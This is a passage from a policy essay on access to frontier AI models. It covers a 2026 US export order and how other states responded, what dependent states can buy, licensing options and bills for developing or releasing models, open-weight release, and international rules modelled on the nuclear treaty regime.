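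Two days after the order, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that measures against them should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

President Macron of France raised the matter at the G7 summit on 17 June. He welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States to share access and promised more money for French AI in case it didn't. He also discussed access through "trusted partners" with other leaders and technology executives (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). When Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis nine days later, the approved organisations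 were American.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the same day that "rules can change overnight" and defined sovereignty as still being able to act when they do. *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026) also quotes him as saying that sovereignty doesn't mean isolation. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the central question for national security "a question of our AI capability", according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

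India pursued both diplomacy and domestic capacity. An unnamed senior official told Das and Aryan that the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government also began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, describes proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and greater use of open-source models. South Korea's science ministry was more reserved. An official said it was confirming the facts and discussing countermeasures, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*.

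Some of the plans politicians mentioned in June were older than the order. The European Commission had published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. Germany was already carrying out a plan to quadruple its AI capacity by 2030, and India was seeking a larger budget for its national AI programme.

### What a dependent state can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a combination of measures. The dollar figures below are their rough estimates.

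| Option | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantees | Political concessions | The producer state may break its promise |
| Running models on domestic hardware | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Most states must import the chips |
| Adapting open-weight models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | New releases may stop |
| Regional pooling | Divided among members | Members must agree on who uses the shared capacity |
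| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled people may leave |
| Basic cyber security | Varies with the state of existing systems | Does not replace the lost model |

A useful access guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if the producer state breaks the agreement. India got less than that. Weeks after the order, its IT secretary, S. Krishnan, met an American official and told reporters that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said the Americans had assured India that access would not be an issue for trusted partners, according to The New Indian Express' *US assures India of stable AI technology access after Anthropic model suspension*. But India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI supply chains, in February, and membership hadn't protected it in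 June. Without published criteria, Washington can decide later who counts as trusted.

Some dependent states have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the chips. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to lobby against a cutoff, although that incentive didn't prevent the June order.

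Running an open-weight model domestically requires less cooperation. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters imply that each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000, including supporting equipment, so the hardware for one copy would cost about $2 million to $3 million. With $100 million, a state could buy the hardware for roughly 30 to 50 copies. That might be enough for security agencies and critical infrastructure operators, but it wouldn't supply a whole economy.

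The chips are mostly American designs, so the state still depends on the United States. But its position improves, because installed chips keep working if Washington stops selling new ones, which gives the state years to adjust instead of hours. The exception would be chips with a remote off switch, which some proposals include.

Open weights are a reliable fallback only if the state keeps its own copy. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association writing for 179 founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia. If such restrictions stopped American cloud companies from hosting Kimi K3, a ministry in another country that used the model through one of those companies could lose its fallback along with its main model. China's proposed licences could also interrupt the supply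 of new weights. A stored copy would remain usable in either case, though it would gradually fall behind newer models.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise important organisations to use two hosted suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to practise switching to an open-weight model. A defence ministry that did not want to send its data to either producer state would have to rely more on its own hardware. Even the United States follows part of this advice. A June 2026 memorandum told its national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

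States can afford larger projects if they pool resources. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The EU already plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe would still import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. Nolan reports that the Commission's sovereignty package aims for an estimated €422 billion of investment over ten years, but the funding is not confirmed. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet the package's strong sovereignty standard.

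Hardware is little use without people who can test and run the models. Dependent states have often lost such people to the United States, but this may be changing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

They also think a state with little money would almost certainly gain more protection today from basic security than from training a model. The known AI-assisted attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, which a state can fix without anyone's permission.

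### Why not train a frontier model?

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its chips soon lose value as better ones appear. A state trying to develop its own frontier AI would also need researchers with experience that only a few companies have, and it would have to spend more each year to keep up with the leading developers.

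Britain has strong researchers, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about five megawatts, a small fraction of what one frontier cluster uses. It has committed £2 billion to increase its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying the ability to run and evaluate models, and that its remaining problem is mainly diplomatic.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a state could wait for training to become cheaper. By the time it could afford to train a model as good as today's best, it could probably already download one for free. Training its own would make more sense as protection against an end to open releases, or as a way to develop expertise.

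Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. Her argument seems right for office work and many public services, but it is less convincing for cyber defence, where the gap can be much larger. In the July tests, Kimi K3 completed no browser attacks, while the strongest closed models often succeeded.

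### Does restriction move demand elsewhere?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction could be counterproductive, because foreign users who lose access to a model may switch to one that nobody monitors. He is mainly concerned with limits on open-weight models, which many poorer countries need because they can't train their own.

Governments that restrict access could offer a governed alternative, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised access. If they don't, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Gomes prefers letting model weights circulate widely and building safeguards into the chips that run them.

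His best evidence of evasion concerns chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or one-twentieth of a 100,000-chip cluster. The case shows that some buyers evade controls, but not how many others the controls stopped. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a stronger claim, also about chips, that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it.

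Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cyber security leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People do get round bans at work, but it is much easier for an employee to open a forbidden website than for a hospital to replace a frontier model. He also points to the more than two million public models on Hugging Face, but that number grew while open weights were freely available, so restrictions on open weights can't explain the growth.

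Gomes's evidence shows that people evade controls and that substitutes are plentiful, but not that restriction increases the total risk. He accepts that restrictions can reduce real dangers in some cases. He published the paper in April, so he couldn't test his argument against the June order.

He would need to measure how many people switch to a substitute when a model is withdrawn, and how good that substitute is. Suppose 100 criminals try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 90 of them, so 10 succeed. The developer then withdraws the model, and some of the criminals switch to an unmonitored open-weight model, where half of those who switch succeed. If 30 switch, 15 succeed, which is worse than before. If 10 switch, 5 succeed, and the restriction has helped. The break-even point is 20. Restriction is therefore more likely to backfire when open-weight models lag the frontier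 by only a short time.

### The satellite navigation precedent

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an earlier example of a service that the United States controlled and other countries relied on. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe funded a system of its own called Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived its older GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

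The possibility of denial may have been enough to motivate the new systems, even among allies. It probably wasn't the only motive, since a government may also want a navigation system for its armed forces or space industry. But Europe's decision to pay for Galileo despite its alliance with the United States suggests that assurances like the one India received may not satisfy a state that can afford an alternative.

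The parallel is weaker on cost. A navigation system's requirements are fairly stable, and its satellites can serve another billion receivers at almost no extra cost. A frontier model soon falls behind, and each additional user needs more computing power. Suppose a state paid for one frontier training run a year from 2027 through 2030, and the first cost $1 billion. If the cost of a run grew 2.4 times a year, the average rate since 2016, the four runs would cost about $23 billion in total. At 3.5 times a year, the rate since 2020, they would cost about $60 billion. Neither figure includes research staff. Growth may slow as power and money run short, but the state would have to keep paying to stay at the frontier.

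A dependent state can download a fairly good substitute for a frontier AI model, which it could not do for GPS. Europe is therefore less likely to copy the American AI industry than it was to build Galileo. But Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even harder to trust with AI, because the private companies that own the models answer to shareholders as well as to their government. Galileo is therefore better evidence that states will look for alternatives than that they will build frontier models.

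### Could restriction create new producers?

If a cutoff persuades a country to train its own models, that country could become another source of proliferation. The new developer would start behind its competitors and might publish its weights to attract users, as Chinese companies did. The UAE already has the open-weight Falcon family, and a British consortium plans to release an open-weight national model. But such a model adds a dangerous capability only if it can do something that existing open-weight models can't. Most national programmes adapt existing models, so they don't create new frontier developers.

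In the short term, restriction may do more to strengthen the other producer state. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries worried about American cutoffs would probably turn to Chinese AI. CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the embargo conflicts with the administration's own plan to export American AI. These arguments about incentives are plausible, but confirming them would require usage data.

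The Innovator reports that several large companies and governments announced at the VivaTech conference in June that they were moving contracts from American technology suppliers to European ones. The conference opened five days after the order, and large contracts usually take longer than that to arrange, so these moves may have begun before the order. Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public-sector systems away from Microsoft.

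Budgets that governments approved after 12 June would be better evidence if they exceeded earlier plans and paid for training new models. New data centres alone wouldn't be enough, because they could also run American or Chinese models. Public tenders could show whether buyers had begun to require a non-American supplier or a fallback they can run themselves.

If the use of Chinese models rose after June, the order may not be the cause, because Kimi K3 came out a month later and may have attracted users by being better or cheaper. Comparing foreign customers with American ones would help separate the two explanations. Both groups lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only foreigners have to fear another ban based on nationality. If, relative to the trend before June, use of Chinese models grew faster abroad than in the United States, fear of a cutoff would be a likely cause. The comparison would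 fail if Washington restricted American use of Chinese models in the meantime.

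## How could licensing change a state's choice?

Licensing gives a government options besides letting everyone download a dangerous model or banning it, both of which it may find bad. A licence is a permission that the government grants on conditions and can later withdraw, so it could let a hospital use a model without letting everyone copy it.

A government can require a licence to develop a model, release it, export it or use it.

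| Licence to | Who applies | What officials check | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | The company planning the training run | Size of the run, security, plans for testing | Permission to continue training |
| Release | The developer of a finished model | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Hosted access, but not downloaded copies |
| Export | Whoever provides the model abroad | The recipient, the country and the intended use | Future shipments and hosted access |
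| Use | The customer | Identity, purpose and security | That customer's access |

A development licence can require good security before there are weights to steal. But officials would have to grant it before anyone can test the model, when they know least about it. An export licence does not restrict criminals at home, and a licence to use a model works only while someone controls access to it. The American letters of June 2026 began as an export restriction and ended with something close to a licence to use Mythos 5, since officials approved a list of its users.

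### From a Senate hearing to competing bills

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a licence to release frontier models, and perhaps to develop them, as one way to enforce such standards.

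Congress has since considered several versions of licensing. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before deployment. The office could have prohibited deployment if a developer had not done enough to prevent the model's use for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Strictly speaking, this was a veto rather than a license, because the office could also have chosen not to review a model.

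A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make Energy Department testing compulsory, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day a developer breaks the rules.

President Trump's June 2026 order made government review voluntary, but members of both parties have since tried to make it compulsory. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

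The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would license the organisations that check developers. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want the government to have a similar power.

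None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, so they mainly require developers to disclose information rather than seek permission.

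### Between open release and a ban

Suppose a state is deciding whether to share a model with a foreign electricity company, which would use it to find flaws in the company's own software. Sharing is worth 2 to the state. If the company passed the model on to a hostile group, or let one steal it, the state would lose 20 from this diversion.

If the chance of diversion is 20%, the expected loss is 4, and the state should refuse. Now suppose it grants a licence on condition that the company passes a security inspection, identifies every user and keeps records. If these checks cut the chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to 1, and sharing pays. In general, sharing pays if

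p < G/L,

where p is the chance of diversion, G the gain from sharing and L the loss from diversion. Here the limit is 10%.

The limit also depends on which company is asking for access. If access were worth 5 to the state because the company was under attack, sharing would be worthwhile at any risk below 25%, so officials could reasonably accept quicker checks.

With ten such companies, the gains add up to 20. If each has an independent 5% chance of diversion, the chance of at least one diversion is about 40%. If a single diversion would do the full damage of 20, the expected loss is about 8, leaving a net gain of about 12. Under an open release, the hostile group would certainly get the model, so the loss would be the full 20. An open release would therefore be the better choice only if its benefits exceeded about 32.

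A licence can also reduce L. The developer of a hosted model can close an account when it notices a diversion, which may prevent much of the damage. But L also falls when the hostile group can get an equally good model elsewhere. If diversion then adds only 5 to the harm, the expected loss at a 20% risk is 1, and the state should share without the checks. A licence requirement therefore needs regular review, because the danger that justified it may pass.

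Nobody has measured these probabilities for real customers. A licensing office would at least start collecting evidence, because it would know how many recipients it had approved and how many had broken their license conditions.

### Which models should need a licence?

The 2024 Senate bill and the FRONTIER Act both use training computation to decide which models to cover. A developer knows that number in advance, but it becomes a worse guide to capability every year. If training efficiency triples annually, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a developer could reach it without being covered by either bill. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the threshold at least every two years, but they could only raise it. Raising it would exempt companies whose models had become ordinary, but dangerous models trained with less computation would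 remain uncovered.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the right thing, but someone has to run them on a finished model. Under the 2024 bill, developers would run tests designed by the government, while the American AI Security Act would have the NSA run them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the act's sponsors, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A law can also combine computation and testing. The 2024 bill used computation to decide which developers must test their models, and test results to decide which models they may deploy.

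Lawmakers must also choose what to compare a model with. The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 set the baseline at what a person could do without any of the frontier models it covered. The FRONTIER Act ignores the risk from information that people can already find outside AI models. A developer therefore couldn't justify a release by pointing to a slightly weaker model that was already public. Allowing that comparison can let small additions to risk accumulate. The drawback of excluding it is that officials might block an American model after a Chinese company had published an equal one.

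### Rules, deadlines and appeals

If the government publishes its licensing criteria, companies can plan for them and courts can check whether officials applied them fairly. The test questions may have to stay secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker might learn from them. Case-by-case orders are faster, which matters when someone discovers a new danger. A law could allow an emergency order that expires after a few weeks unless officials show that the model fails the published criteria.

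There is disagreement over how strict the criteria should be. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic had lost two models to a letter from that department four months earlier, so it has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval.

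The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had caused damage on that scale. Safety advocates objected that the draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The requirement that the risk be imminent is a particular problem for open weights, because a serious risk may not yet be imminent when the developer is about to publish the model, and no judge can recall the copies after publication.

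Deadlines protect developers from an office that never decides. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. China's proposed automatic licences for open releases would normally mean an even shorter wait. But an understaffed office might miss the deadline on the most complicated model, which could also be the most dangerous. A government can still act against a hosted model after its release, but it can't recall open weights, so a law could treat a missed deadline as a refusal for open releases.

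The 2024 bill would have entitled a developer whose model was blocked to an explanation, a second review and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary. The two reviews and the appeal could each have taken 90 days, so a developer that went through all three could have waited about nine months. That is longer than the four-to-seven-month lag AISI found in open-weight models' hacking ability. By the time the developer won its appeal, a competitor might already have published an equivalent model.

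These appeals were also open only to developers. Customers can lose just as much, as the legal company Legion did in June, and defenders may not have time to appeal. Officials could approve emergency response teams before an attack, and let a software foundation vouch for volunteer maintainers who don't belong to an organisation that could apply.

### A proposal for three tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers that determine who may use them. Tier 1 is for learning. Its models are deliberately limited, so anyone could download them anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and business, and users would have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as the models became more capable. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, through monitored access. Independent bodies such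 as national AI safety institutes would assign the tiers.

They would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its purpose and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

A fairly weak model that runs part of a power grid could therefore belong in Tier 3. The rule is cautious, but a single mistaken rating can put a system in too high a tier. If each of the four ratings had an independent 10% chance of being too high, about 34% of systems that belonged in Tier 1 would end up in a higher tier.

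It is difficult to base a tier on autonomy because autonomy depends partly on the software around a model. Toh and Jain rate a system 0 if it only answers prompts and 4 if it can acquire resources or start other agents. As they acknowledge in discussing open weights, someone who downloads a model rated 0 can connect it to tools and give it much more freedom. The original rating would then be a poor guide to the resulting agent's autonomy.

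The safety test creates a similar problem. If people can remove a model's safeguards, the model would get the narrowest access its tier permits, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. People have removed safeguards from open-weight models before through cheap retraining, so a regulator that applied the test strictly might close most of the open part of Tier 2, while a lenient regulator would have to ignore the test.

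The proposal also leaves unclear how the tiers would apply as the technology improves. Toh and Jain describe Tier 3 models as "at or near the frontier", but they want tests of dangerous capabilities to decide where Tier 3 begins. If Tier 3 moves with the frontier, a model that can help make a pathogen will eventually drop to Tier 2 while remaining just as dangerous. If the boundary stays fixed, increasingly cheap models will belong in Tier 3, and regulators will have to supervise many more developers. The proposal's formulas require access to narrow as risk rises but don't specify by how much.

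Toh and Jain admit that restricting access would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish anyway. They expect their system to make the spread of frontier models less frequent and more expensive, but not to end it.

### Why open weights are hardest to license

Most licences work because the issuer can take away something the holder needs. A laboratory that mishandles dangerous bacteria can lose its permit and have to stop. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the developer or the government, so neither can enforce conditions by threatening to withdraw access.

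The government has to make its whole licensing decision before a model's weights are released, and it has to judge the versions other people could make as well as the original. The 2024 Senate bill counted open release as a form of deployment. The FRONTIER Act classes the release of weights as a substantial modification if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, so passing an assessment as a hosted model might not be enough. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which it retrained the model to be dangerous, are a better guide to what such an assessment should include than tests of the original model alone.

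A requirement to keep control of a model after release would amount to a ban on open weights, because developers can't shut down downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But the bill covers a system offered to others only if it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Many open-weight models would probably fall outside it because their developers give them away.

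A state can compromise by letting approved researchers download the weights under contract. It then knows who has copies and can punish anyone who breaks the terms. But Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and the files were public within a week. Each approved copy makes it more likely that someone will divert the weights, and a single leak turns the arrangement into an open release.

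The EU takes another approach. In its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, it acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU instead asks developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

### What happened to encryption controls

In the early 1990s, the United States tried to license the export of strong encryption, which people could copy for almost nothing. It classed encryption as a munition because adversaries could use it to hide their communications. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that these controls failed. Academics published the methods, programmers shared the code, and American companies lobbied against the restrictions.

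Officials also proposed that encryption products include a back door for the government, and they opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive branch decisions helped end most restrictions by 2000, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

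Some lighter controls remained. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export most commercial encryption products after a one-time government review. Programmers could publish source code if they sent officials a copy or its web address. Exports to countries under an American embargo were still restricted. The government had largely given up deciding which foreigners could have encryption, but it still learned what companies were selling and what programmers were publishing. China's proposed automatic licences for open-weight models would serve a similar purpose.

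The encryption precedent is strongest for models that are already public. It is weaker for a new frontier model, because training one takes a huge number of chips, whereas a good programmer anywhere could write encryption software from a published description. A government therefore has a real chance to delay a new model's first release. A delay is also easier to justify than restrictions on encryption were, because encryption mainly protects its users and restricting it weakened the defence of ordinary people, while a model that finds software flaws also helps attackers.

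### The case against licensing

Licensing could protect large companies from competition. Testing and paperwork costing $10 million a year would take 1% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $50 million one. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act limits assessment by licensed organisations to companies that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

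These exemptions address much of the objection, but they could let a small company distill a dangerous model from a larger one and publish it. Testing the model's capabilities would catch this better than checking the company's size, and the government could pay for the tests so that newcomers didn't have to.

A government could also use licences to reward its friends. The events of June make this fear reasonable, but they happened without a licensing law. American developers may therefore face either licences with published rules or private letters without them. The 2024 bill would have required standard scoring rules, reasons for each refusal and annual statistics on review outcomes. Such requirements make favouritism easier to detect, but they don't prevent it, especially if officials can cite secret intelligence.

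How much licensing burdens research depends heavily on how the law defines its terms. Few universities could afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so most wouldn't need a licence for their own models. But their researchers may still need access to a company's model before its release to check it for dangers. The 2024 bill defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, which might have included sending it to outside testers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. Toh and Jain would require access for auditors in both of their upper tiers.

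In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the more extraordinary a government intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

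Kapoor and Narayanan think an attempt to stop proliferation would lead to licensing. In their view, a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to control open releases and even hosted access. It would need more power with every advance, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat the system. They, like Toner, would put the effort into preparing society for attacks, for example by testing the defences of schools and hospitals and paying people who report software flaws.

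They point out that the internet also brought new kinds of attack, including some by 15-year-olds who took major websites offline. Society responded mainly with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. They concede that the transition was painful and that government action on security might have reduced the harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan's test doesn't rule out every licence. A law passed by Congress would still be precautionary and restrict developers for what others might do, but it wouldn't bypass the normal process as an unexplained order does. They consider voluntary review before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time, and they accept that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run. A short compulsory review of the few most capable models is fairly close to that position, unlike permanent control of every open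 release.

Critics of restriction ask its supporters where they would stop. A licensing law could set limits by naming the capabilities it covers, capping the length of each review and expiring after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would then have to examine what the delays had achieved before extending them.

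## How could international rules change a state's choice?

A licensing law lets a government stop its own companies from publishing a dangerous model, but it can't stop a foreign company from publishing one that is just as capable. Before a government gives up the benefits of opening access, it will want to know what other governments will allow. An international agreement could make it more confident that other governments will restrict access too, or make opening access less attractive to any state.

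### Assurance and penalties

In the earlier two-state example, a state gains 4 by opening a dangerous model. If the two states suffer all the harm themselves, each prefers to restrict as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. Each only needs good evidence that the other can and will stop its companies from opening such a model, so neither has to threaten the other.

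Everyone can see an open release, but nobody can recall the weights once they are online. Verification therefore helps most before a release, when a government could check that its rival's licensing office is refusing applications. It would also help detect secret breaches, such as a state giving the weights to an ally.

If part of the harm falls on other countries, evidence isn't enough to make a state restrict access, because the state gains by opening access no matter what the other state does. It gains 1 if the other restricts and 2 if the other opens. A penalty of 1.5 would stop a state from opening first, but not from following a rival that had already opened. A penalty above 2 would make restriction the better choice in both cases.

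| What the two states do | Payoffs with no penalty | Payoffs with a penalty of 3 for opening |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 0 each | 0 each |
| One opens | 1 for the opener, −3 for the other | −2 for the opener, −3 for the other |
| Both open | −1 each | −4 each |

The threat of a penalty also has to be believable. If a state thinks there is only an even chance that other countries will impose it, the penalty has to exceed 4. Officials may well doubt the threat, since cutting off trade also hurts the countries that do it.

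A reward that a state loses by opening has the same effect as a penalty. Suppose each state that restricts receives chips, or access to another country's models, worth 2.5. A state that opened would then lose 2.5 and gain only 1 or 2. If a penalty works, nobody has to impose it, but someone has to keep supplying a reward for as long as the agreement lasts.

The two producer states, China and the United States, would respond to different pressures. The United States already denies Chinese companies its best chips, so it can't threaten to cut them off, but it could offer to sell some in return for restraint. Other governments could press the United States by closing their markets to American models.

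### The nuclear bargain

Many proposals for AI borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under its central bargain, as Gomes summarises it, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In exchange, the countries that have them promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

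*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how the IAEA enforces its rules. Inspectors look for secret nuclear facilities and report to the agency's board, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish anyone itself. The Council can impose sanctions or use force, but the United States and China can each veto these measures. An AI agency that copied this arrangement couldn't punish either of the countries whose companies build frontier models.

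The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is good but incomplete. Nearly every country has joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left before its first test. Iran joined, but Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 over long-standing concerns about its ambitions, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) mentions. It is hard to know how many more countries would have built a bomb without the treaty, because some had little need for one or relied on an ally's for protection.

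In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep anyone else from getting the bomb. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and how restraint would benefit them all.

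The United States may struggle to win China's agreement to international rules while American models are well ahead. China may become more interested in restricting access as its companies catch up, but a close race also gives both countries more reason to cut back on safety.

The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The IAEA began work in 1957 with rules that covered only research reactors and small power plants, and did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. Open-weight models follow the frontier within months, so an AI agency that developed at the IAEA's pace could spend years writing rules for models that anyone could already download.

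### Certifying whole states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. States would agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into its law and have a national regulator oversee its companies. The organisation would check that the law met the standards and that the state enforced it.

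The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already assesses countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws, and puts those with weak controls on a black or grey list.

Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They could also stop selling specialised chips to those states. Governments do something similar in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards. The United States can bar airlines from a country that doesn't meet the standards, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet them.

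With most sanctions, each country would rather let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would address this by eventually making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country could then lose its own certificate and its access to every other certified market.

Wide participation matters because a penalty that is too small may have no effect. Suppose ten equally large markets could each impose a loss of 0.3 on a state that opened a dangerous model. Together they could impose a penalty of 3, which is enough to deter opening in the two-state example. If four of them did not take part, the penalty would fall to 1.8, and a state whose rival had already opened would open too.

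Some evidence suggests that trade measures work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects. But an agreement on dangerous AI would require states to give up a possible military advantage, which may be much harder than accepting a rule about trade.

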